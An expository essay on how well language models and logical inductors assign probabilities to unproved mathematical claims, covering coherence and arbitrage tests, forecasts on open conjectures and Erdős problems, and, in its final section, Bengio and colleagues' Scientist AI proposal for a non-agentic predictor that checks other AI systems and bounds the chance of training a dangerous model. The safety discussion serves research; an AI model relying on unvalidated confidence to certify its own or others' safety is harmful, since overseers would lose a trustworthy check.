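The argument resembles the proofs about logical inductors, in which a persistent bias would let a trader profit without limit. For a language model, the bias would instead let training lower the penalty. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result about every fast selection rule, whereas the argument about language models covers only adjustments that a particular network can easily learn.

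| | Logical inductor | Base language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Every fast selection rule that is continuous in prices | Adjustments based on confidence in the top answer, if they are easy to learn |
| Claims covered | Every sequence of decidable sentences that a fast program can print | Questions like those in the training text |
| When it applies | In the limit, sometimes only on rare days | To a finished model |
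| Support | Proof | Proof of one step, partial results for two others, and experiments |

Suppose a model answers long multiplication problems immediately, and 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. A fast program can check these answers by casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9. Every answer that fails the check is wrong, so the model's confidence in it should be zero rather than 60%. A logical inductor's prices would lose such a bias in the long run, but a language model's confidence could keep it if the network cannot carry out the check before it starts to answer.

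Calibration on several kinds of question at once is a form of multicalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it when the model can easily distinguish the kinds, as with trivia and algebra. They do not expect the full list of probabilities for possible answers to be calibrated, because the model would have to learn too many adjustments. They also do not expect calibration on questions unlike the training text, such as those chosen because people often get them wrong.

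### Stated confidence and reinforcement learning

Developers often train models for mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a model no incentive to report its confidence honestly, because the confidence it reports doesn't affect the reward.

A proper scoring rule gives the model an incentive to state accurate confidence. Suppose the training also subtracts from the reward the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 for a stated confidence of 90%, and 0.24, the lowest possible, for 60%.

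Even with such rewards, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidences cluster on a few values, for right and wrong answers alike. Such confidences can't help decide which answers to trust, even if they are calibrated. The paper attributes part of the problem to models writing their confidence as text, which training can improve only through the overall reward. Its method instead reads the confidence from the network in a form that training can adjust directly. The paper reports that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those it compared, on both mathematics and code.

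*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same clustering and proposes a fine-tuning method to prevent it, applied before reinforcement learning. The model is trained on confidences for both right and wrong responses, but on the reasoning of right responses only, so it can learn when to state a low confidence without learning to imitate bad solutions. Across 16 benchmarks, some of them mathematical, the method reduced the clustering and brought confidence closer to accuracy.

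Reinforcement learning does not always increase the calibration error. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with earlier instruction training, before and after further reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The questions come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and from the AIME and AMC school competitions:

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
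|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 36.3% | 0.481 | 0.351 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.710 | 0.731 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 4.4% | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| AMC 2023 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| AMC 2024 | 7.8% | 11.5% | 0.670 | 0.492 |

After the extra training, the model's calibration error was lower on four of the five sets but still very large. Before the training, the model got none of the AIME 2025 questions right, so its calibration error on that set, 64.5%, equals its average confidence.

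Much of the improvement in calibration may have come from better answers. If the model was overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On MATH this sum was 69.5% before training and 71.4% after, so confidence barely changed while accuracy rose by 15 points. On AMC 2024 the sum fell from 74.8% to 60.7%, which suggests that confidence fell there. The model was badly calibrated from the start, so these figures don't show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated base model.

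### Forecasts of success on open conjectures

Competition problems have known answers, and models may have seen some of them in training. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used open conjectures instead. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model stated a probability of success for each, then worked on them all for about three weeks, with access to the web and calculation software.

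Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that were already settled and five without a suitable true-or-false statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, although its average stated probability was 61.7%. Every band was overconfident:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
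| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error was 0.513. The mean squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every conjecture. Forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09, though nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

The probabilities still helped to rank the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, but only five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that mathematicians can use such probabilities to help choose which problems to try first. They report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction to another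 problem for a complete proof.

The model chose the conjectures itself, but that does not explain its overconfidence, because a forecaster that is calibrated at every level stays calibrated if we keep only its forecasts of 50% or more. The model could still be well calibrated over all the mathematics problems people give it, since open conjectures in geometric analysis would be a tiny share of them. The claims that a selection rule picks out to expose a hidden bias can be a similarly small share of the total.

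The sample is small, and its members are not independent because one argument solved two linked conjectures and another solved three. Khaitan and colleagues checked the nine solutions with the proof assistant Lean, although some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain them.

These forecasts also differ from a logical inductor's prices in that they give the probability that the model will prove or disprove a conjecture, not the probability that the conjecture is true. A forecaster could be almost certain that a conjecture is true and equally certain that it will not find a proof. Of the 87 conjectures, 75 were still open at the end, so the experiment could not test probabilities for the truth of most of them.

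### Whether related probabilities fit together

Coherence tests can be run before anyone knows which claims are true. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. More generally, suppose a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1 + δ on average, over N such pairs. Exactly N of the 2N statements are true, so the average probability is too high by δ/2, or too low by |δ|/2 if δ is negative. The expected calibration error over all the statements is therefore at least |δ|/2, whichever ones are true. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) concerns calibration certificates of this general kind, which don't require the answers.

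Passing the negation test proves little, however, because a model can pass it perfectly by giving 50% to everything.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, including historical and scientific ones. Each came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They tested six models on 400 of the claims and a seventh, GPT-4o, on 100 to save money. In the simplest method, they asked a model for each probability five times and averaged the answers.

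GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to a total more than five percentage points away from 100% in 82% of pairs, and more than 15 points away in 46%. Asking the model to think step by step hardly changed these figures (80% and 46%). Averaged over all seven models, the total was off by more than 15 points in 64% of pairs.

On average, the models correctly gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original in only 58% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 66%. The models did better with the more general claims, giving them a higher probability than the original in 72% of pairs on average. The test is slightly stricter than the laws of probability because it counts equal probabilities as failures. Freedman and Toni defend this by saying that they chose the claims so that each pair should differ in probability. A model that rounds to the nearest five points could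 still fail by giving both claims the same number.

### Measuring incoherence by arbitrage

A ten-point gap in probability matters more near certainty than near 50%, and violations of different logical relations need a common scale to be compared. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) score incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities.

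If prices were fixed, a trader could repeat a profitable trade forever, so Paleka and colleagues limit the profit by making prices change with each trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee regardless of which claims are true.

If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, the best trade moves the claim to 60.4% and its negation to 39.6%:

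| | Gain on the claim | Gain on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | ln(0.604/0.7) = −14.7 cents | ln(0.604/0.5) = +19.0 cents | 4.3 cents |
| The claim is false | ln(0.396/0.3) = +27.7 cents | ln(0.396/0.5) = −23.4 cents | 4.3 cents |

For probabilities a and b of a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big).$$

Probabilities of 50% for a claim and 60% for its opposite give a profit of 1 cent. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 5.7 cents. The profit is larger because 1% is a strong statement that fits badly with only 89% for the opposite.

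Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasts of world events. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, then combined them into groups of logically related questions. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups, with a separate request for each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, often allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent:

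| Relation between the questions | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more likely than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and Q | 24% | 23% |
| "P or Q" fits the probabilities of P and Q | 48% | 48% |
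| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

Implication is an easier test to pass than negation because it only requires two probabilities to be in the right order, while negation requires them to sum to 1. The lower failure rate for implications therefore doesn't show that the model handles implication better.

More coherent forecasters were generally more accurate. The total arbitrage score correlated with mean squared error at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Part of this may reflect general ability, since models' error rates on a standard academic exam also correlated with these forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38. The check on conditional probabilities correlated more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

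Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a model by replacing its probabilities with the trader's corrected ones. The corrected forecasts were more coherent on the relations used for the correction, but they were not reliably more coherent on other relations or more accurate. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the forecasts, so correcting a few chosen relations is not enough to satisfy it.

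Logical relations also affect how we should read sampled answers. If some answers are "in the 1920s" and others are "in 1926", counting them as rivals exaggerates the model's uncertainty. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) counts support for a general answer as support for a specific answer that implies it, and raises the uncertainty score when specific answers contradict each other. On four question-answering benchmarks, this score ranked first on average among the uncertainty measures compared. A mathematical equivalent would be to treat "n = 12" and "n is even" as compatible.

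Freedman and Toni tested models from 2024, as did Paleka and colleagues. None of these three experiments used mathematical claims. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether current models give coherent probabilities to a mathematical claim, its negation and the claims that imply it.

### Claims that a model cannot look up or compute

A direct test of logical uncertainty would have a model assign probabilities to claims whose truth it can neither remember nor work out. There seem to be no published calibration tests of this kind for unproved lemmas, conjectures that mathematicians later settled, or the outputs of long programs.

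Recent papers are a good source of fresh claims. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026 and drew a random sample of 200 from about 1,900 that appeared to be open. They gave these to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only the conjectures the previous model had left unresolved. The models claimed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. Another run of the same model accepted 84% of these solutions, but experts did not check them.

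Their work, together with Khaitan and colleagues' study, suggests what a good test would need:

- **Fresh claims.** The answer must be missing from both the training text and any search results. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's list of open conjectures included five that it wrongly described as open, although published work had already settled them.
- **True and false claims in similar numbers.** Published lemmas are nearly all true, so a model could do well on them by always answering "true". Adding altered, false versions would help only if the changes were hard to spot.
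- **Exact wording.** Some of the counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' study were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which the mathematicians probably meant to exclude. A model might give the intended conjecture 90% and the literal one 5%.
- **Forecasts before any attempt at a solution.** Otherwise, the test measures how well the model can check its own proof.
- **Enough independent claims.** With 256 claims at 80%, chance alone can easily move the frequency of truth by five points in either direction. Five such bands would need about 1,300 claims, and more if some of the claims stand or fall together.

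Programs could meet these conditions more easily than conjectures. A researcher could write thousands of new programs that each run for hours, ask a model for the probability that each output will be even, and then run the programs. If the outputs look random, a good forecaster should answer about 50%. If the code shows that the output must be 0, 1 or 2, the forecaster should be nearly certain of that before the program runs, and its probabilities for the three values should sum to about 100%. These programs would test calibration, coherence and the ability to learn a pattern before the individual cases are settled.

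*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) comes close to such a test. It measures how often leading models correctly predict whether a program will stop on every input, using tasks from a 2025 software-verification competition. A model that predicts that a program can run forever must also supply a machine-checkable description of how. This requirement guards against lucky guesses, but it favours cases the model can solve, and a calibration test must also include cases it can't.

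In a test on conjectures, the ones settled first may also not be typical. In Jenne and colleagues' study, about 60% of the solutions claimed on the first pass were counterexamples, compared with 6 of 17 on the third. If this pattern holds for correct solutions, false conjectures tend to be settled sooner than true ones. A forecaster whose probabilities were well calibrated for the whole sample would then seem, during the first few years, to have given the conjectures too high a probability of being true.

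## The record of forecasts on open problems

The most direct test of how well anyone judges unproved claims would compare dated probabilities for conjectures with how mathematicians later settled those conjectures. No large collection of such forecasts seems to exist. The nearest substitutes are data on how long conjectures stay open, a few forecasts by mathematicians, and the problems that AI systems have solved since early 2026.

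### How long conjectures stay open, and how often they are false

In 2013, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied how long well-known conjectures take to be proved. They could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has a 1% chance of proof each year and so takes 100 years to prove on average. But they warned that their data were incomplete and that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern.

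A larger catalogue covers problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom started it in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. "Open" in this catalogue means only that Bloom knows of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems, when it had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed. A forecaster can score well on such problems by searching the literature for existing solutions.

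There is no reliable figure for how often conjectures turn out to be false. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had settled five problems that Bloom considered especially hard and interesting, proving three conjectures and disproving two. Those five results are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The rate also depends on how the problems are worded. One of Erdős's favourite problems is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 match. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists each value as a separate conjecture, so two of the three must be false.

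### Forecasts by mathematicians, markets and models

According to Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert told an audience around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that the youngest people present might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none of them would see a proof that $2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. His order was exactly backwards, since Kuzmin proved that $2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental in 1930, Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

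More systematic records cover questions that are still open, so nobody can score them yet. William Gasarch has polled researchers on whether P equals NP, roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P does not equal NP, and by 2019 the share was 88%. A share of votes is not a probability, since each of the 88% might be 60% sure or 99% sure.

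Prediction markets have mostly covered what AI would achieve. They put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before the end of 2025 at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. An OpenAI model then reached a gold-medal score in an internal test, though the markets' criteria were slightly stricter. This is weak evidence of bad calibration, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

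Khaitan and colleagues collected the main scored forecasts by an AI system, in which a model greatly overestimated how many conjectures it would settle. A smaller record concerns confidence in finished proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems whose authors already had solutions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, it first claimed six correct proofs and then withdrew one of those claims.

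### An inequality with no known counterexample

A reasoner without a track record might count confirmed cases instead, but this has badly misled people in number theory. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. The usual estimate of π(x) is the logarithmic integral, li(x), which adds up the approximate density of primes, 1/ln t. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li gives about 78,628. In 1914, the best table of primes stopped just above ten million, and the estimate was too high everywhere anyone had looked. Littlewood proved that year that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often.

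No one has found a specific x at which π(x) exceeds li(x). Jan Büthe showed in 2015 that π(x) stays below li(x) from 2 up to $10^{19}$. Bays and Hudson showed in 2000 that π(x) is larger somewhere near $1.4\times10^{316}$. The first crossing therefore lies between these two numbers.

What a reasoner who relies on frequencies should have believed depends on what counts as a case. By Laplace's rule, after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m cases all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1):

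| Unit counted as one case | Successes so far | Chance that the next case succeeds | Chance that all succeed up to $10^{316}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number | $10^{19}$ | $1-10^{-19}$ | $10^{-297}$ |
| A power of ten | 19 | 95% | 6% |

The chance that the inequality holds for every x is zero on either count, because m has no upper limit. Anyone who became nearly certain of the general claim must have also assumed something else, such as that exceptions tend to show up early.

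Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated in 1994, under two unproved hypotheses, that the inequality holds for about 99.99997% of numbers if each range between successive powers of ten counts equally. A reasoner who was nearly certain of each case would have been right almost every time, so a calibration test on individual cases would not have exposed any error about the general claim.

### The Mertens conjecture

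The second case involves a function μ(n), which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n from 1 up to x. For example, M(10) = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| is less than $\sqrt x$ for every x above 1.

The evidence for the Mertens conjecture was stronger than a long run of successes alone, because the inequality $|M(x)| < \sqrt x$ held by a wide margin. Cohen and Dress had checked it up to x = 7.8 billion by 1979, and between x = 200 and that limit, $|M(x)|$ never exceeded $0.571\sqrt x$. If the nonzero values of μ were coin tosses, $|M(x)|$ would exceed $\sqrt x$ about 20% of the time. A reasoner who compared both hypotheses with the data would have correctly rejected the coin-toss model, but would also have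 become more confident in the Mertens conjecture, which is false.

Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. They showed that $M(x)/\sqrt x$ rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009, without finding an x where either happens. Greg Hurst has since checked every x up to $10^{16}$ and found no counterexample. Kotnik and te Riele proved in 2006 that the smallest counterexample is below $e^{1.59\times10^{40}}$, a number with about $7\times10^{39}$ digits, and later papers have lowered this bound.

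Robert von Sterneck had proposed a stronger version, that |M(x)| stays below $\tfrac12\sqrt x$ beyond x = 200, which failed sooner. The first counterexample is x = 7,725,038,629.

The proof shows why the numerical evidence was misleading. $M(x)/\sqrt x$ behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and each wave rises and falls as ln x increases. The sum becomes large only where many waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele used 2,000 of the zeros to find such a place. Extending the calculations from 7.8 billion to $10^{16}$ moved ln x only from 23 to 37, while the best upper bound now known for the first failure is at ln x of about $10^{19}$. Someone who knew about the waves had good reason to treat the calculations as a very small sample.

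### How fast AI systems settle open problems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how this shocked mathematicians.

Epoch AI then built a benchmark to measure such progress more systematically. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five.

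By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, had solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That took under three months. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year would give about 0.17 solutions in that time. Bloom had estimated that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Many of the 17 came from a single release on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of results from an unreleased model, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The repository contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family settled one of those problems,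 the success rate was about 9%.

| Set of problems | Problems | Reported as settled | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, official run | 68 | 2 | Both |
| Epoch AI, all attempts with Astra | 68 | 5 | All 5 |
| The same list, solved by anyone by 29 October | 68 | 17 | Required only for Epoch AI's own attempts |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 families | About 42% of the main results |

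### Checked and unchecked results

For Epoch AI's own attempts, a program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement, uses only permitted axioms, and can be rechecked by Lean's core. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the problem mathematicians meant, so Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI had translated into Lean.

OpenAI's release is more mixed. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error the day after the release appeared, and revised fourteen others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean proof. By late November, about 42% of the main results still had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de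 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Scoring forecasts against unchecked results carries these errors into the scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to many claims and 80% are true, but 5% of the published answers are wrong. The apparent frequency of truth is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%. The distortion is smaller if most of the flawed proofs have true conclusions.

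Waiting for formal proofs has a drawback too, because it favours claims that are easy to formalise. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

### Which problems get settled

Epoch AI's repeated attempts show that settled problems are far from a random sample, because some problems suit the model and most do not. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on the five problems it solved, including all six attempts on one of them. It failed in all 172 attempts on the rest. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 7%, the chance of six successes in six attempts on one problem would have been one in several million.

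Jenne and colleagues found hints that false conjectures tend to be settled first, which could considerably distort a forecaster's record. In an invented example, a forecaster gives each of 1,000 conjectures an 80% chance of being true, and 800 of them are true. AI systems refute half of the false ones (100) but prove only a quarter of the true ones (200). Only 67% of the 300 settled conjectures are then true, although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated across all 1,000.

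Knowing which problems remain unsolved would put bounds on the share of claims that turn out to be true. With 200 claims proved, 100 refuted and 700 open, that share must be between 20% and 90%. The width of this range always equals the share of claims still open, so for Epoch AI's list it is 75 percentage points.

OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, though Sutherland has asked it to. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone there would have thought of some of the questions and suspect that the model posed them itself. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the 722 manuscripts were those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

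Chance adds a further error. If 100 independent claims each have an 80% probability of being true, the standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points, so results from 72% to 88% would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 claims. If the 100 claims came in pairs that were either both true or both false, the standard error would be 5.7 points. OpenAI's manuscripts average about two to a family, and one sign error brought down three of them.

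The 17 settled Erdős conjectures could already serve as a small test. The benchmark doesn't ask models how likely each conjecture is to be true, but a researcher could ask them, without internet access, for a probability for each of the 68 conjectures and score the 17 whose answers are known. The models Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October have published knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared. Even if all 17 forecasts were 80%, the standard error of the share that proved true would be about 10 percentage points.

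## What calibrated credences could say about the safety of an AI design

The designers of an AI system may want to know whether a mathematical claim about it is true before anyone can prove it. The claim might be that a training method has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous system. If a predictor gives this claim a credence, or probability, of 99%, the designers still have to decide how much to rely on that credence.

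### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and others, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data, and the prior falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. The intended uses include speeding up science, checking other AI systems' actions for danger, and helping researchers build more capable systems safely.

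LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded, has developed the plan further. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would be intelligent but have limited means of acting and as little goal-directedness as possible.

Calibration alone would not make such a system trustworthy, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. A model trained on human text may be calibrated about what people write but not about what is true. If 99% of papers on new training methods claim the method is safe, a model could correctly assign a 99% probability to the next paper making that claim, regardless of how many of the methods are unsafe.

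In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate "the author wrote X" from "X is true" in the training data. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. For everything else, the predictor has to estimate whether X is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone wrote it.

### What the predictor converges to

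The predictor's target is $P_n(y\mid x)$, the probability that Bayes's rule gives to a statement y in context x after n observations. The training penalty is zero only if the predictor's probability, $Q(y\mid x)$, equals the target on every query. With more computation, Q is supposed to approach $P_n$.

This target helps little with unproved mathematics. Bengio and colleagues note that $P_n$ may be 0 or 1 for anything that follows deductively from the data. If the axioms settle whether a training method satisfies its bound, the ideal answer is then 0 or 1, even if nobody has found a proof. An estimate of 70% is either 30 points too low or 70 points too high, and the theory provides no way to judge whether 70% was reasonable given the work done so far. Bengio and colleagues attribute the predictor's uncertainty about such claims to limited computation and leave measuring it to future work.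 The theorems about logical inductors concern the probabilities assigned to such claims before they are proved.

Bengio and colleagues give a guarantee against overconfidence. In one version, the predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above 95% when the target is below 90%, or below 5% when the target is above 10%. The share of queries on which it fails tends to zero as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that Q converges to $P_n$ on nearly all the queries people ask.

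Even then, the predictor can be overconfident on rare queries. Suppose it fails on one query in 100,000, and one query in a million asks about a safety bound for an AI system. Failures then outnumber safety queries ten to one, so the predictor could fail on every safety query.

The predictor can spend more computation on a query by generating a proof sketch and estimating the probability of each step. For example, if a bound follows from three lemmas, the predictor might assign 95% to the first, 90% to the second given the first, and 80% to the third given both. The bound then has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. If each estimate is five points too high, the correct figure is about 57%, so small errors can add up over a long argument.

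Limited computation can also make the world model miss a good theory altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests giving the model all existing scientific theories as one remedy. This would help with known ideas, but not if a training method has a flaw that nobody has thought of.

### Beliefs about another program

Levine gives a simpler example, in which two programs read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots provably cooperate. If they search only for proofs of up to k symbols, they still cooperate once k is large enough, but finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system is an open problem.

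A FairBot defects unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate, however likely cooperation is. Levine suggests that an agent could instead use the probability a logical inductor assigns to the sentence "the opponent cooperates". The theorems don't guarantee that this probability is accurate for any particular opponent. But the opponent's move soon settles the question, so an agent that plays often can check how accurate its probabilities have been. Claims about the safety of a training method, by contrast, may stay open for years.

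### One claim and many records

A calibrated predictor can be badly wrong about the kind of claim that matters most. In this invented record, it gives 99% to 10,000 claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lemmas | 9,800 | 9,780 | 99.8% |
| Safety bounds for new training methods | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All claims given 99% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated at 99%, yet two in five of its safety claims are false. Someone who asks about a new safety bound should use the second row. But the claim also belongs to other groups, such as claims about neural networks, claims with a detailed proof sketch, and claims that the designers hope are true. The share of true claims may differ from group to group.

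The members of a narrower group resemble the claim more closely, but fewer of them have been settled. The narrowest group contains only the claim itself, so its frequency of truth is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which yet. Multicalibration protects against errors in groups chosen in advance, provided that each group has enough settled claims.

### How many settled claims it takes

Suppose designers will rely on a predictor's near-certain claims only if fewer than one in 1,000 are false. If the error rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent claims would be $0.999^n$. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, they need

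$$0.999^n \le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

That means 2,995 settled claims without a single error. If one turns out to be false, the number needed rises to about 4,740. Shorter records say much less:

| Settled claims, all correct | Error rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% and above |
| 100 | 3% and above |
| 1,000 | 0.3% and above |
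| 3,000 | 0.1% and above |

If mathematicians settled one such claim a week, settling 3,000 would take about 58 years. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions aviation's safety standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing an error rate of one in a billion from a record of claims alone would take about three billion claims.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent and that the next one comes from the same population. Safety bounds for related systems may rely on the same lemma and fail together. A record built on routine lemmas doesn't help assess such bounds, as the 10,000 claims above illustrate.

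Some safety claims are also much easier to refute than to confirm. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is a good example. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even with safety checks, would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training penalty, and prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

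Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase a band's share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. To illustrate how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be, they consider a harm that requires 10,000 errors, each with a 1% chance. If the errors were independent, the probability would be $10^{-20{,}000}$, but the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the true share could be far larger.

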